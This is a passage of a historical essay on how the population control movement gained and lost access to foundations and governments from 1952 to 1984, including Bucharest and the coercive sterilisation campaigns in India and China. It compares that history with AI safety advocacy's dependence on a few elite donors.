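# The population control movement's loss of elite access and what it suggests for AI safety advocacy

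## The two movements and the question that connects them

At a United Nations conference in Mexico City in August 1984, the United States reversed about two decades of its policy on world population. Its delegation told other governments that population growth was "neutral as a variable" in development, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). It also announced that American money would no longer go to foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion.

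The decision affected the population control movement, the foundations, experts, charities and officials who had sought since the 1950s to slow population growth, mainly in poor countries. The movement had relied on a few wealthy donors and receptive officials. People who want governments to reduce severe risks from advanced AI now rely on similar support, and in September 2026 the Trump administration publicly attacked effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of their money and staff. People concerned with AI policy can study the population control movement from its first grants to its aftermath, which nobody can yet do for AI safety advocacy.

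The comparison is about how the two movements gained influence and how they might lose it. It has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, just as the events of 1984 did not settle whether population growth harmed poor countries. The open question is whether the population movement lost its standing because of how its leaders had built that standing, or because an election brought in people who would have opposed the movement anyway.

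### Three aims, often confused

Population control and family planning have different aims, though people in the field often used the terms as synonyms. Population control aims to lower the growth rate of a whole population, and its measure of success is a national figure such as the birth rate. Family planning provides services, chiefly contraception, that let people choose the number and timing of their children. It succeeds when couples have the children they want, however many that is. The population control movement used family planning as its main means of lowering birth rates.

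In *Population Policy* (1967), the sociologist Kingsley Davis distinguished family planning from population control. He wrote that couples do not plan the size of a nation's population, just as they do not plan the growth of its income. Family planning could at most prevent births that parents did not want, and he expected the remaining births to keep population growth extremely fast in poor countries. South Korea's programme, one of the most active, aimed to reduce annual growth to 1.2 per cent by 1980, a rate at which the population would still double in about 60 years. Davis also cited a description of the "target women" in Taiwan's programme by the Population Council, a research organisation at the centre of the movement. These women did not include those who wanted more children, so the programme did not try to change how many children people wanted. Davis favoured stronger measures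 and so had reason to stress these limits, but the distinction holds whether or not one shares his preference.

He also suggested why the movement's leaders left the matter vague. Arguing openly for zero population growth would have alienated possible supporters, since most nations and most religious and ethnic communities rejected it. Treating population as a medical task put it in the hands of doctors, whom the public respected. *Foundations of Fertility Policy*, an article on domestic policy in the United States, treated "family planners" and "population controllers" as separate camps that might have to join forces to protect their earlier political gains. On that view, they were allies with different purposes, so their alliance could break up.

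The later reproductive health approach, adopted at a UN conference in Cairo in 1994, holds that policy should serve women's health and rights, not population targets. The conference's Programme of Action placed contraception alongside care in pregnancy and childbirth and treatment of infertility and sexually transmitted diseases. It called for women to help lead and design the services, and it rejected all coercion. Governments could keep demographic goals in their development strategies, but they were not to impose them on clinics as "targets or quotas for the recruitment of clients".

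A made-up case shows how far the three aims diverge. Suppose women in some district have six children on average and want five. A family planning programme that prevents the sixth birth has achieved its aim. It has made little progress towards population control, because families of five still produce rapid growth. Someone applying the reproductive health approach would also ask, for example, whether the women survived their deliveries and whether anyone pressed them to use a method they did not want.

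### The organisations and the main dates

Six organisations recur in the history.

- The Population Council carried out and paid for research, training and contraceptive development. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, John D. Rockefeller 3rd set it up after he failed to persuade his fellow trustees at the Rockefeller Foundation to put significant money into reproductive technology.
- The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the family's philanthropies, confined itself at that time to demographic research.
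- The Ford Foundation became a major funder of the Council, and its officers argued in 1968 that lowering birth rates abroad had to rank high among the aims of any foundation that cared about people's welfare.
- The International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), a federation of national family planning associations, set up its headquarters in London with the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger as its first president, according to Congressional Digest's *Family Planning and International Population Control Timeline*.
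- The US Agency for International Development (USAID), since dissolved, became the main channel for American population assistance, meaning foreign aid for family planning, contraceptives and population research.
- The UN population fund (UNFPA) is the lead UN agency on population and reproductive health. The United States was its largest government donor until 1985, according to KFF's *UNFPA Funding and Kemp-Kasten* (2017), an explainer that KFF, a health policy research organisation, still updates.

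The main events between 1952 and 1994 run as follows.

- 1952: Rockefeller incorporates the Population Council in November. IPPF begins work in the same year.
- 1954: The UN holds its first World Population Conference, in Rome, where experts exchange scientific information.
- 1959: President Eisenhower says that a birth control programme is not appropriate business for government.
- 1961: The US government creates USAID, and Congress authorises research on family planning in the Foreign Assistance Act, a step noted in KFF's *The U.S. Government and International Family Planning & Reproductive Health Efforts*.
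- 1965: In his State of the Union address on 4 January, President Johnson promises to "help deal with the explosion in world population", and USAID starts its population programme under that mandate.
- 1966: The UN Secretary-General issues a statement by 12 heads of state on the harm of population growth and the need for family planning. Davis credited Rockefeller with initiating it.
- 1967: The UN opens a trust fund for population activities, from which UNFPA, in *About us*, dates its own beginning. Other accounts give 1969, when the fund became the UN Fund for Population Activities, as UNFPA's notice of the renaming records. It became the UN Population Fund in 1987 and kept the old initials.
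- 1968: USAID begins to buy contraceptives for developing countries. Paul Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb*, a bestseller that, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, introduced the general public to the idea that population control was urgent.
- 1969: President Nixon sends Congress a message on population, ten years after Eisenhower's refusal.
- 1974: Governments meet in Bucharest for the first UN population conference at which states, and not only invited experts, take part.
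- 1984: At Mexico City the United States announces its new position, including the abortion rule that people still call the Mexico City policy.
- 1985: Congress passes the Kemp-Kasten amendment, which bars US funds to any organisation that the president finds to support coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation.
- 1994: In Cairo, 179 governments approve the Programme of Action.

### Access, dependence and opportunity

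Elite access is the ability to shape decisions through direct contact with officials, funders and experts, without an organised body of voters. According to PAI's *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance*, William Draper and Cass Canfield were among the leading outsiders who urged President Johnson after the 1964 election to make the United States a leader on population. USAID launched its first population programme within a year and had provided about $10.5 million by 1967. PAI is an advocacy group that Draper and Canfield helped to found, so it has an interest in presenting them as important, and the order of events does not prove that their advice was decisive. Their approach to Johnson does show how elite access worked, because a few people who could get the president's attention made their case to him directly.

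An elite-dependent movement gets most of its money and influence from a few donors and decision-makers. The Population Council, for example, received more than 40 per cent of its budget from Ford Foundation grants between 1954 and 1968. Access and dependence often go together, but they are different. The head of a large trade union may see ministers every month and still have members' dues and votes if the meetings stop. An organisation that relies on one foundation's grants and a few friendships in government has much less to fall back on.

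Neither term covers the political surroundings, which sociologists call the political opportunity structure. This means the features of a political system, such as who governs and which allies hold office, that make a movement more or less likely to succeed. The history of the Mexico City policy is a simple example. Republican presidents have imposed it and Democratic presidents have lifted it, and according to KFF's *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, last updated February 2026), it has been in force for 23 of the past 42 years. A clinic abroad that referred women for abortions could therefore qualify for American money one year and lose it the next without changing anything it did.

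Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, traced the idea to a 1973 study of protest in which Peter Eisinger asked why some American cities had seen extensive riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s while others had not. Eisinger found riots most likely in cities whose governments were partly open to citizens. Very open cities drew grievances into ordinary politics, and very closed ones suppressed them. Charles Tilly later extended the pattern to protest in general, arguing that people with routine access to the authorities seldom protest because they have easier ways to get what they want. The founders of the population movement had that kind of access. If Tilly was right, they had little reason to build a mass following while officials were receiving them, and so had little to fall back on when the officials changed.

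Meyer repeated a warning that he and William Gamson had given in 1996, that the concept risked becoming "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". Other critics objected that it leaves too little room for what activists choose to do. Both complaints apply to the population case, where it is easy to blame any defeat on the political climate after the fact. The concept is more useful if one names the features in advance, such as which party holds the presidency, which allies hold office and which officials draft the policy. Party is an unreliable guide before 1984, however, since Eisenhower, who wanted government kept out of birth control, and Nixon, who brought population to Congress, were both Republicans.

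### AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including its use in weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of human control over it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff traced the field to a few research groups of the early 2000s that depended on a small circle of private donors. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, took its name in 2011, and people from the movement came to dominate the field's philanthropy over the following years. Its main grantmaker, the foundation Open Philanthropy, had given the field $330 million by 2023. Much of this went to field-building, which means funding research, training, conferences and organisations so that a subject gains experts and standing. After ChatGPT was released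 in November 2022, the field's funders and organisations moved a large part of their effort from technical research to policy. Campos and Schiff called the field elite-led, with little public participation. They warned that relying on a few donors exposes it to those donors' troubles, such as the scandal around the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They also cautioned that such broad descriptions misrepresent many of the people and organisations involved, so "AI safety" and "effective altruism" are not interchangeable names. Their account stops soon after 2023, before the movement's recent dealings with the Trump administration.

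### Three kinds of loss

"Losing access" can mean several things, and the population movement lost three of them at different speeds and to different degrees.

The first is a hearing, which a movement loses when officials stop consulting its people or stop giving their advice any weight. A memorandum of 30 May 1984 in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library provides limited evidence of this. The White House Office of Policy Development had written the draft position for Mexico City, and the State Department, USAID's parent department, had two weeks to comment on it. One memorandum cannot show whom the drafters had spoken to beforehand, but it does show that the president's own political staff had taken over the writing.

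Before 1984, a foreign organisation could take American family planning funds and pay for abortion work with other money, provided it kept the accounts separate. A rule introduced that year made each organisation choose between its abortion work and the American funds. The government kept the family planning programme itself open. According to KFF, its budget ranged from about $300 million to $600 million a year in the years when the rule applied only to family planning money.

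The movement's last loss was its official rationale, the reason a government gives for acting. *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy* called the earlier American effort exceptional because it explicitly aimed to change the demographic structure of other countries. The White House policy statement of 13 July 1984, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (1)* folder, removed the basis for that aim by calling population growth "of itself, a neutral phenomenon". Later passages still said that rapid growth diverted resources from needed investment.

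The recovery was just as uneven. President Clinton lifted the abortion rule in 1993, and by 1994 the American government was again taking a leading part in population policy, at Cairo. But the governments there based their agreement on reproductive health, not the old rationale. AI safety advocates' losses could come in a different order. Private donors pay for most of their work, so a hostile administration could stop listening to them and reject their account of the risks while their budgets stayed intact.

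## How foundations made population growth a government concern, 1952 to 1973

In the 1940s John D. Rockefeller 3rd pressed his fellow trustees at the Rockefeller Foundation to act on population growth, and at his urging the foundation organised a survey of public health and population in the Far East in 1948. The survey found rapid growth and a need for fertility control, education and better farming. The trustees chose to fund farming. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Population Related Fields* attributes this choice to politics. Americans quarrelled over birth control, and many foreign governments thought plans to limit their populations were unsuitable or imperialist, while work on food supply was far less controversial. Foundation staff called their interest in population "human ecology", partly to play down any connection with family planning.

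Rockefeller therefore built an organisation that did not need the trustees' consent. In June 1952 he and the National Academy of Sciences sponsored a conference on population at Williamsburg, Virginia. A proposal there for a permanent council led to the Population Council. Rockefeller gave it $100,000 of his own money and soon afterwards $1.25 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council*. The Ford Foundation gave $600,000 and another $1.4 million later in the 1950s. The Rockefeller Foundation set up its own population programme only in 1963, after several of the Council's projects had succeeded.

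A rich man could start this way without persuading a board or the public. But he drew on a small circle, which included people whose views would embarrass the movement. Frederick Osborn helped found the Council and was its president from 1957 to 1959. He was also for many years secretary of the American Eugenics Society, which wanted to improve the supposed quality of populations by influencing who had children. The Council made regular grants to the society while he was the Council's president.

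### Training the experts

When the foundations began spending, researchers had done little work on population in developing countries, and nobody had a framework for policies to lower birth rates there. *How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement Change the International Population* (Elkind, 2015) traced how grants filled this gap. Fellowships drew students into demography, the statistical study of populations, including many who had meant to study something else but found funding here. Universities added courses to meet the demand. Graduates then staffed new centres and trained more students, so each round of grants increased the number of people who could use the next.

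In its first five years the Council gave fellowships to 69 students from 21 countries. During the 1960s Ford set up population centres at the universities of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Chicago and North Carolina, where up to half the students might come from abroad. The Council also funded and staffed UN training institutes in India, Chile and Egypt, and supplied their teaching materials.

The field sometimes grew in ways its donors had not planned. In the late 1950s the Rockefeller Foundation and the Population Council asked the school of public health at Johns Hopkins University to train specialists, and the foundation urged the school's head to visit Pakistan's national family planning programme. After the visit the school proposed trial projects there, which the Council helped support. The projects needed trained staff, so Johns Hopkins asked the Rockefeller Foundation for more money. The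 foundation refused, and the Ford Foundation instead financed a new division of population studies. Many of the division's graduates became advisers to family planning programmes.

The career of Mercedes Concepcion, a Filipina statistician, shows how a grant could lead to a law. Merchant's *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* recounts how the Council's demographic director invited her to take a doctorate in the United States on a Council fellowship. Ford founded a population institute at the University of the Philippines in 1964 and made her its director. Four years later President Ferdinand Marcos chose her to lead a government committee on population, which recommended state family planning services. Marcos signed the policy into law in 1971, and USAID and UNFPA provided most of the programme's money. The donors had expected something like this, because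 they believed heads of state would accept advice on population more readily from local scientists than from Americans.

The foundations did not introduce the idea everywhere. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru announced India's family planning programme in 1951, before the Council existed, and his announcement helped bring in the American donors. Elites in several other countries already used contraception and wanted the poor to use it. But French-speaking countries, which sent far fewer students to the United States, mostly stayed out of the Council's programmes. This suggests that American training mattered. However, demographers from those countries usually studied in France, where the profession favoured higher birth rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of American training.

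### A reason to act and a plan

The leading American demographers did not at first recommend population control. In the mid-1940s Frank Notestein of Princeton and Kingsley Davis, who later criticised family planning programmes, expected poor countries to follow Europe through the "demographic transition". Death rates would fall first and birth rates later, with fast population growth in between. They blamed colonial rule for holding back the industrialisation that would complete the process. By 1948 Notestein was arguing that population growth itself kept farming societies poor.

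The Rockefeller Foundation had become the largest patron of his research office in 1944, and Merchant thinks that scepticism among its advisers probably changed his mind. *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy* gives an intellectual reason: imported medicine was cutting death rates in poor countries much faster than they had fallen in Europe, without the economic change that had lowered European birth rates. Both explanations could be true, but Merchant's rests largely on the order of events, which makes the donors' influence plausible without proving it.

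The best-known economic argument for population control began with a pamphlet. In 1954 Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from the Dixie Cup, sent "The Population Bomb" to prominent people in business and foreign policy. (Paul Ehrlich took the title for his bestseller 14 years later.) Moore warned that overpopulation would lead to poverty, communist revolution and finally nuclear war. He convinced the president of the World Bank, Eugene Black, that loans to countries with fast-growing populations would achieve nothing. Black could not send those countries' leaders a pamphlet so frank about American interests, so he asked Notestein for a text that appealed to their own. Notestein replied that he had no evidence that rapid population growth prevented development, and the Bank then paid Princeton for a study to provide that evidence.

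Ansley Coale, a Princeton demographer, and the economist Edgar Hoover published the study in 1958. Coale projected India's population 30 years ahead under several birth rates, and Hoover estimated the national income for each. They assumed that households with fewer children would save more, and that these savings would fund investment and so raise output. They also assumed that additional people would not add enough output to offset the larger number sharing it. In their projections, income per person after 30 years was 40 per cent higher if birth rates fell by half than if they did not fall.

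That is a gain of roughly 1.1 per cent a year, which would be valuable for a poor country. But the gain followed from the model's assumptions. The model did not imply that high birth rates would prevent India from developing, though advocates presented it as if it did. Coale himself wrote in 1967 that high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier" to economic and social development.

The Population Council gave governments a second argument, that their citizens already wanted contraception. It promoted surveys of women's knowledge, attitudes and practices, and by 1970 researchers had completed about 400 in at least 50 countries. Interviewers asked, in vague terms, whether women approved of couples doing something to avoid having too many children, and whether they wanted more children themselves. Some respondents gave the answers they thought the interviewer wanted. Merchant concludes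 that demand for contraception was probably higher than the Council had expected, but almost certainly lower than the surveys suggested. The results nevertheless supported the 1966 statement on family planning by 12 heads of state, which Bernard Berelson, the Council's communications director, had drafted.

The Ford Foundation also sent advisers, mostly academics, to governments, and paid for clinics and for studies of how much people used them. In India its staff helped arrange the sale of condoms through five companies, and a Ford-funded campaign in 1968 put pictures of a two-child family on billboards across the country. India had started the first national programme in 1952 and Pakistan the second in 1959. Another 14 countries had programmes by the end of 1967.

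### From Eisenhower's refusal to Johnson's address

The argument reached the US government through a committee that President Eisenhower appointed to review military aid, led by William Draper, a retired general. Moore at once sent Draper a copy of his pamphlet for every member and pointed him to Coale and Hoover's study. Draper interpreted his instructions broadly, to include economic aid. With help from Moore and Robert Cook of the Population Reference Bureau, another advocacy organisation, he added a short passage on population to the committee's final report of 1959, despite some members' doubts. In it, the committee recommended that the United States help countries that wanted to slow their population growth.

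Eisenhower publicly rejected this part of the report but accepted the rest. He said he could imagine nothing more clearly "not a proper political or governmental activity". America's Catholic bishops had announced that they would oppose any government programme to promote birth control, at home or overseas. Eisenhower left the work to private philanthropy, which suited the foundations' position but denied them the government money Draper had wanted.

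Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought religious objections had prevailed over scientific advice. After leaving the White House in 1961, he arranged for the National Academy of Sciences to study world population, having already decided that the study would endorse Draper's recommendation. The Population Council paid for it. The panel mostly repeated Coale and Hoover's results, and its 1963 report called on the government to support the kind of research and field work the Council did. President Kennedy then offered family planning assistance to any country that asked for it.

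This change had begun before the Academy's report, to which Merchant attributes it. Less than two years into Kennedy's term, a State Department official told the UN General Assembly that the United States would support more population research and link it to development aid. Rockefeller was also trying to influence the department directly. According to *155. Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, on 20 November in one of the Kennedy years he brought Secretary of State Dean Rusk together with about 30 foundation executives to discuss population in an apartment at Radio City Music Hall in New York.

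Such contacts got population advocates a hearing much more often than a decision. In November 1964 Rockefeller asked Rusk to support a presidential commission on population. According to the Office of the Historian, the State Department opposed the idea because it feared a commission would make decisions "more difficult and controversial". President Johnson promised action in his State of the Union address two months later, but his staff remained cautious, and by the end of 1965 they had settled on treating population as a scientific matter and helping only governments that asked. Johnson was bolder in his speeches. He said in 1965 that $5 put into population control was worth $100 invested in economic growth, and he raised the subject at least six times in the first two months of 1966.

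Rockefeller spent about nine months trying to get Johnson to sign the world leaders' statement. Johnson declined in the autumn of 1966. Rockefeller approached 25 heads of state in developing countries to make the document more attractive, then put his case to Johnson in person in May 1967. Officials, who were watching the Vatican throughout, advised Johnson in June to sign, partly because a new papal encyclical was ambiguous enough for them to read it favourably. He agreed on condition that other leaders signed too, and by December the statement had 30 names. In July 1968 Pope Paul VI condemned all contraception except abstinence, and the US government told its embassies to decline comment.

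### The hearings and the earmark

Congress moved faster than the White House. Senator Ernest Gruening, a Democrat from Alaska, held hearings on population between 1965 and 1968. In the 1930s, when he was a federal administrator, opposition had forced him to abandon a government birth control programme in Puerto Rico. About 120 witnesses testified at the hearings, and Elkind reports that they included almost every major figure in the population lobby. Many of them came from organisations that the same few foundations had supported since the 1950s, so a senator who heard their very similar arguments might have overestimated how independent they were.

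The title page of the U.S. Senate's *Population Crisis* (1968) shows that in its later sessions Gruening's subcommittee was considering bills to reorganise the State Department and the health department around population growth. The money came through the foreign aid bill. In April 1967, 19 senators backed an amendment authorising $50 million a year for three years for voluntary family planning programmes abroad. They included J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, its senior Republican. A citizens' committee at a White House conference in December 1965 had asked for twice as much money. In an oral history kept by Columbia University, the campaigner Mary Lasker said that senators halved such figures to look prudent, and would have halved a request for $50 million as well.

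The amendment became Title X of the foreign aid law and included an earmark, a sum that officials may spend on only one purpose. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said it wanted to stop officials treating family planning as "a fringe operation". Congress also allowed USAID to supply contraceptives for the first time. The State Department concluded that leaders of both parties wanted the executive branch to act much faster, through the UN and private organisations where practicable, and to fund only voluntary programmes. A departmental analysis conceded that Congress had partly led the way, according to the Office of the Historian's *286. Editorial Note*.

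It is hard to say how much of this the movement caused. Moore and Draper had been buying full-page newspaper advertisements that urged the president to act and readers to write to Congress, and Merchant attributes most of the later growth in USAID's population budget to their campaign. But many legislators had their own Cold War motive, because they thought poverty made countries vulnerable to communism. The pill and the cheap intrauterine device had also arrived in the early 1960s, and Americans had become more willing to discuss birth control. The foundations had not created these conditions, but they had experts and a worked-out programme ready when Congress wanted to spend.

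### USAID overtakes the foundations

The balance between government and foundation funding for population work changed abruptly. Elkind's figures for American government spending on this work abroad show the change when compared with Ford's population budget in the year the foundation's assets peaked.

| Year | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | US government | $2.1 million |
| 1966 | Ford Foundation | $25 million |
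| 1970 | US government | $117.5 million |
| 1980 | US government | $354.3 million |

In the mid-1960s Ford was spending about 12 times as much as the government, but by 1970 the government was spending nearly five times as much as Ford had at its peak. American prices roughly doubled during the 1970s, so spending rose by at most about 50% in real terms that decade, far less than the table suggests. Merchant gives USAID a budget of $10 million for 1965, but the lower figure used here fits better with PAI's total of about $10.5 million for the whole period up to 1967.

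USAID soon adopted its own strategy of mass contraceptive distribution, which later drew heavy criticism. The foundations could not match USAID's budget, and recession shrank their assets in the 1970s. They largely left family planning services to the government and paid for work that USAID neglected, such as reproductive biology and research into why people wanted the number of children they had.

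Draper had sought this result in 1959, and it made the movement dependent on USAID. Ford's trustees could support an unpopular cause for years if they believed in it, but USAID needed money from Congress and took direction from officials who served the president.

The UN followed the United States in taking up population growth. Catholic and communist governments had long limited it to collecting statistics, until Sweden and India got population onto the General Assembly's agenda in 1962. The trust fund it set up in 1967 had a small budget and at first paid only for demographic research and training. In May 1969 a panel led by Rockefeller urged the UN to do more, and that year the fund, now called UNFPA, began to help governments set up family planning programmes. The new agency benefited from Congress's wish to send aid through the UN. The United States provided most of UNFPA's budget in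 the early years, so the movement now had an international institution, but one that still depended on decisions in Washington.

### Nixon and the Rockefeller commission

President Nixon gave the movement more public support than any president before him. In a message to Congress on 18 July 1969, he proposed a commission on population growth in the United States and called for family planning services to reach, within five years, everyone who wanted them but could not afford them. *Time* reported that his plan would add $150 million to the $64 million a year the federal government was spending on birth control. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, said in *Statement by Rep. Gerald R. Ford* (1969) that the commission could not begin work too soon. Nixon signed the act creating it in March 1970, as he recalled that December in *Statement on Signing the Family Planning Services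 and Population Research Act* (1970). Rockefeller became the commission's chairman, more than five years after he first asked Rusk for such a body.

The commission reported in March 1972. Resources' *Report on Population* quotes Rockefeller's covering letter, which told the president that further growth of the American population would bring "no substantial benefits" and recommended gradual, voluntary stabilisation. On 5 May he and two other members presented the report at the White House. In *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Population Growth*, Nixon (1972) thanked them but rejected some of their most contested advice. He called abortion "an unacceptable form of population control" and opposed giving minors unrestricted access to contraceptives.

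Nixon was six months from an election and may well have been seeking Catholic votes, but the direct evidence is thin. He gave moral reasons and did not mention the campaign, and he had already taken the same position on abortion in April 1971, when he changed the rules for military hospitals. Stephen Mumford, an advocate of population control, claimed that Catholic bishops had threatened Nixon politically, and attributed this to Rockefeller. SourceWatch's *Report of The Commission on Population Growth and the American Future* repeats the claim second-hand.

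Nixon did not turn against the wider cause. The commission's subject was the United States, and American spending on population programmes abroad continued to rise after he dismissed its advice. In 1972 Rockefeller lost only the argument over abortion and teenagers' access to contraception, even though he had chaired the president's commission and could deliver its report to Nixon in person.

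## Why support had weakened before 1984

In May 1973 about two dozen population experts met at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Bellagio to discuss foreign aid for family planning. All were men, nearly all had a background in demography or medicine, and only two came from poor countries. Some expected the next year's UN conference in Bucharest to produce a worldwide agreement on slowing population growth. Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, was less confident. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he mentioned an emerging "backlash" in his summary of the meeting for John D. Rockefeller 3rd. Critics thought the experts had oversold population control as a cure for social ills, that they stressed family planning at the expense of other health care, and that rich countries were trying to buy development cheaply.

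### Bucharest

The American government wanted the Bucharest conference to agree on numerical goals for lower population growth. A planning paper published by the Office of the Historian listed goals for developing countries, developed countries and the world. American officials had already tried these ideas out at UN meetings, and believed that many governments liked them but hesitated to say so openly.

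*Environmental Malthusianism and demography* (Merchant, 2022) describes a disagreement within the movement about birth-rate targets. William Draper, by then the American representative on the UN Population Commission, wanted them for every country. The Population Council's demographers, who advised the commission, wanted governments only to promise contraception to everyone who wished to use it.

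Governments of poor countries, joined by communist and Catholic states, rejected both proposals. The poor countries blamed their poverty on the terms of world trade and demanded the New International Economic Order, a programme to change those terms, which the General Assembly had adopted earlier that year. An Indian delegate, Karan Singh, said that "development is the best contraceptive", which became the conference's best-known line. Delegates added more than 300 amendments to the draft World Population Plan of Action, and a majority refused to recommend smaller families. The final text treated population as one part of development and affirmed people's right to decide freely how many children to have and when. It also called for health services to treat infertility as well as prevent unwanted births.

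These governments had not turned against contraception. Many were already accepting family planning aid from USAID and the Population Council, and they risked nothing by giving a speech at a UN conference. But the movement had spent years telling American officials that leaders of poor countries shared its view, and had collected the leaders' signatures to prove it. That claim was much harder to make after Bucharest. Oscar Harkavy, who ran Ford's population programme, later wrote that the conference had disturbed donors' general assumption that rapid population growth held back development.

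Some of the dissent came from inside the UN's population fund. Michael Carder attended the conference as a demographer for the fund. A few months later, *Bombast in Bucharest* (Carder and Park 1975) described global population control as the product of decades of "softening up" by private bodies such as the Rockefeller and Ford foundations.

### Rockefeller changes his mind

Berelson had drafted a speech for Rockefeller to give at Bucharest that concentrated on lowering birth rates. Joan Dunlop, an aide whom Rockefeller had hired in 1973 to bring a fresh view, went through the draft line by line and objected that it said little about family health, the distribution of income or the views of people in poor countries. She had also told Rockefeller that very few men controlled all the money and ideas in the field and that they had stifled innovation. Dunlop and Adrienne Germain, another advocate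 of women's health, wrote the version he delivered. In it he called for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of population work and for urgent attention to the role of women.

Many specialists in contraception and family planning took the speech as a professional and personal rejection, according to PRB's *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council*. Sheldon Segal, who headed the Council's medical division, felt that Rockefeller had "sold them out". Berelson stepped down almost immediately because of ill health, though the quarrel probably contributed. His resignation letter warned the Council against losing sight of population, and in 1975 he told Rockefeller that things had changed "in my view for the worse".

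Rockefeller still supported the Council. When he met its senior staff that September, he stressed his support so carefully that his aide, Dunlop, worried he would seem to be retreating from his speech. But Dunlop changed the Council's course by persuading him, and in 1976 the two chose George Zeidenstein as its next president, against the advice of Berelson and Harkavy. Zeidenstein called himself a feminist and had run Ford's office in Bangladesh, where he supported local women leaders.

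The movement's access to government also depended on individuals, several of whom died in the 1970s. Hugh Moore died in 1972, Draper in 1974 (four months after the Bucharest conference), and Rockefeller in 1978. Their organisations survived, but their successors could not simply inherit friendships with presidents or secretaries of state.

### Feminist criticism and Ford's withdrawal

Betty Friedan, Germaine Greer and Margaret Mead were among the feminists who went to Bucharest. Many of the women there protested that the draft plan paid too little attention to women. Greer argued that women who had no alternative to childbearing would never be motivated to contribute to society in any other way.

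Feminists' deeper objection was to the purpose of population programmes. If a programme exists to lower the national birth rate, its managers can count a woman as a success even if she dislikes the device they gave her and did not understand its risks. Feminists wanted local women to run the services, and they wanted better education and jobs for women, which they expected to reduce birth rates as well. They opposed both forced sterilisation and abortion bans because both took the decision away from the woman. This set them apart from the conservatives who attacked the movement in the 1980s, even when the two groups cited the same abuses.

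Reimert Ravenholt, who directed USAID's Office of Population, thought the main obstacle to lower birth rates was a shortage of contraceptives. He bought them in bulk and promoted schemes in which workers delivered them door to door. Critics said his office paid more attention to how many contraceptives it shipped than to what happened to the women who received them.

The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device with a tail string that could carry bacteria into the womb, became their best-known example. Its American manufacturer, A. H. Robins, sold it to doctors in the United States in sterile packs, but offered USAID unsterilised devices in bulk at a 48 per cent discount. USAID bought them for clinics abroad, whose staff had to disinfect each one before inserting it. In June 1974 Robins suspended American sales after reports that some women who became pregnant while using the device had suffered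 severe infections or died. USAID recalled its supplies the next year, and in 1979 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an investigation of the sales to USAID.

Women on Ford's staff were making a similar case. The historian Susan Hartmann, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, wrote that Ford had paid for contraception to limit population growth rather than to meet women's needs. By the end of the 1970s, Germain was running Ford's population work in Bangladesh, where the foundation supported organisations led by women.

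Around 1981 Ford ended its separate population programme. The feminist critique had weakened the case for it, but Ford also acted because its assets had shrunk in the 1970s, USAID was spending far more on the same work, and a new president was reorganising the whole foundation. Ford had not left the subject for good, and Elkind found that in the early 1990s it helped the women's health advocates who prevailed at Cairo. But in 1984, when the movement most needed private money to replace the government's, Ford, one of its largest early donors, no longer had a population programme to provide it.

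### Compulsion in India and China

In April 1976 Karan Singh, India's health minister, announced a new national population policy. Less than two years after his remark at Bucharest, he argued that India could not wait for development to lower its birth rate. The policy allowed state governments to make sterilisation compulsory.

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents in June 1975, beginning the period known as the Emergency. State governments competed to exceed their sterilisation quotas. Some withheld teachers' pay until they had brought in enough people for the operation, or refused licences and housing to men who could not show a sterilisation certificate. In some villages the police rounded men up. India recorded about 8.3 million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry led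 by J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, later reported 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and anger over sterilisation was widely thought to have contributed to its heavy losses in the north.

China began to limit most couples to one child around 1980. Its birth rate had already fallen steeply in the 1970s, during a campaign for later marriage and fewer children. Enforcement was especially severe in 1983, when officials ordered sterilisation for couples with two or more children and abortion for unauthorised pregnancies. The health ministry recorded more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions that year. Those totals do not show how many people had consented.

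Western funders did not design either campaign. India's government set the quotas there, and in China, Merchant notes, natural scientists had won a contest with social scientists for authority over population. But some Western-backed institutions still supported both governments. The World Bank continued to lend for India's programme during the Emergency, and its president, Robert McNamara, welcomed India's new determination after a visit in November 1976. UNFPA began a $50 million programme in China in 1980, funding work including the census, training and contraceptive production. It maintained that it funded neither abortion nor coercion. USAID had no programme in China, but the United States was UNFPA's largest government donor. In 1983 the UN gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's family planning.

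The award was a serious misjudgement, because the movement's mainstream had always said it wanted voluntary programmes. The demographer Ansley Coale said in 1988 that forcing people to use contraception was more likely to bring down a government than to lower the birth rate. He was speaking with hindsight, as Indian voters had removed Gandhi in 1977.

Compulsion also probably brought little economic benefit. In the National Research Council's *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1986), a panel of American economists and demographers compared China's birth limits with the farming reforms it began in 1979. Real rural income per person rose by 15 per cent a year between 1979 and 1984, and the panel thought slower population growth accounted for little of this. It added that drastic legal limits on childbearing were likely to reduce individuals' welfare greatly.

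These cases made the factual dispute about population growth more important. As a reviewer argued in The New York Review of Books in the 1980s, if rapid growth does no harm, the central reason for a population policy disappears, and the moral case against interfering with people's families becomes stronger.

### What Ehrlich predicted and what demographers claimed

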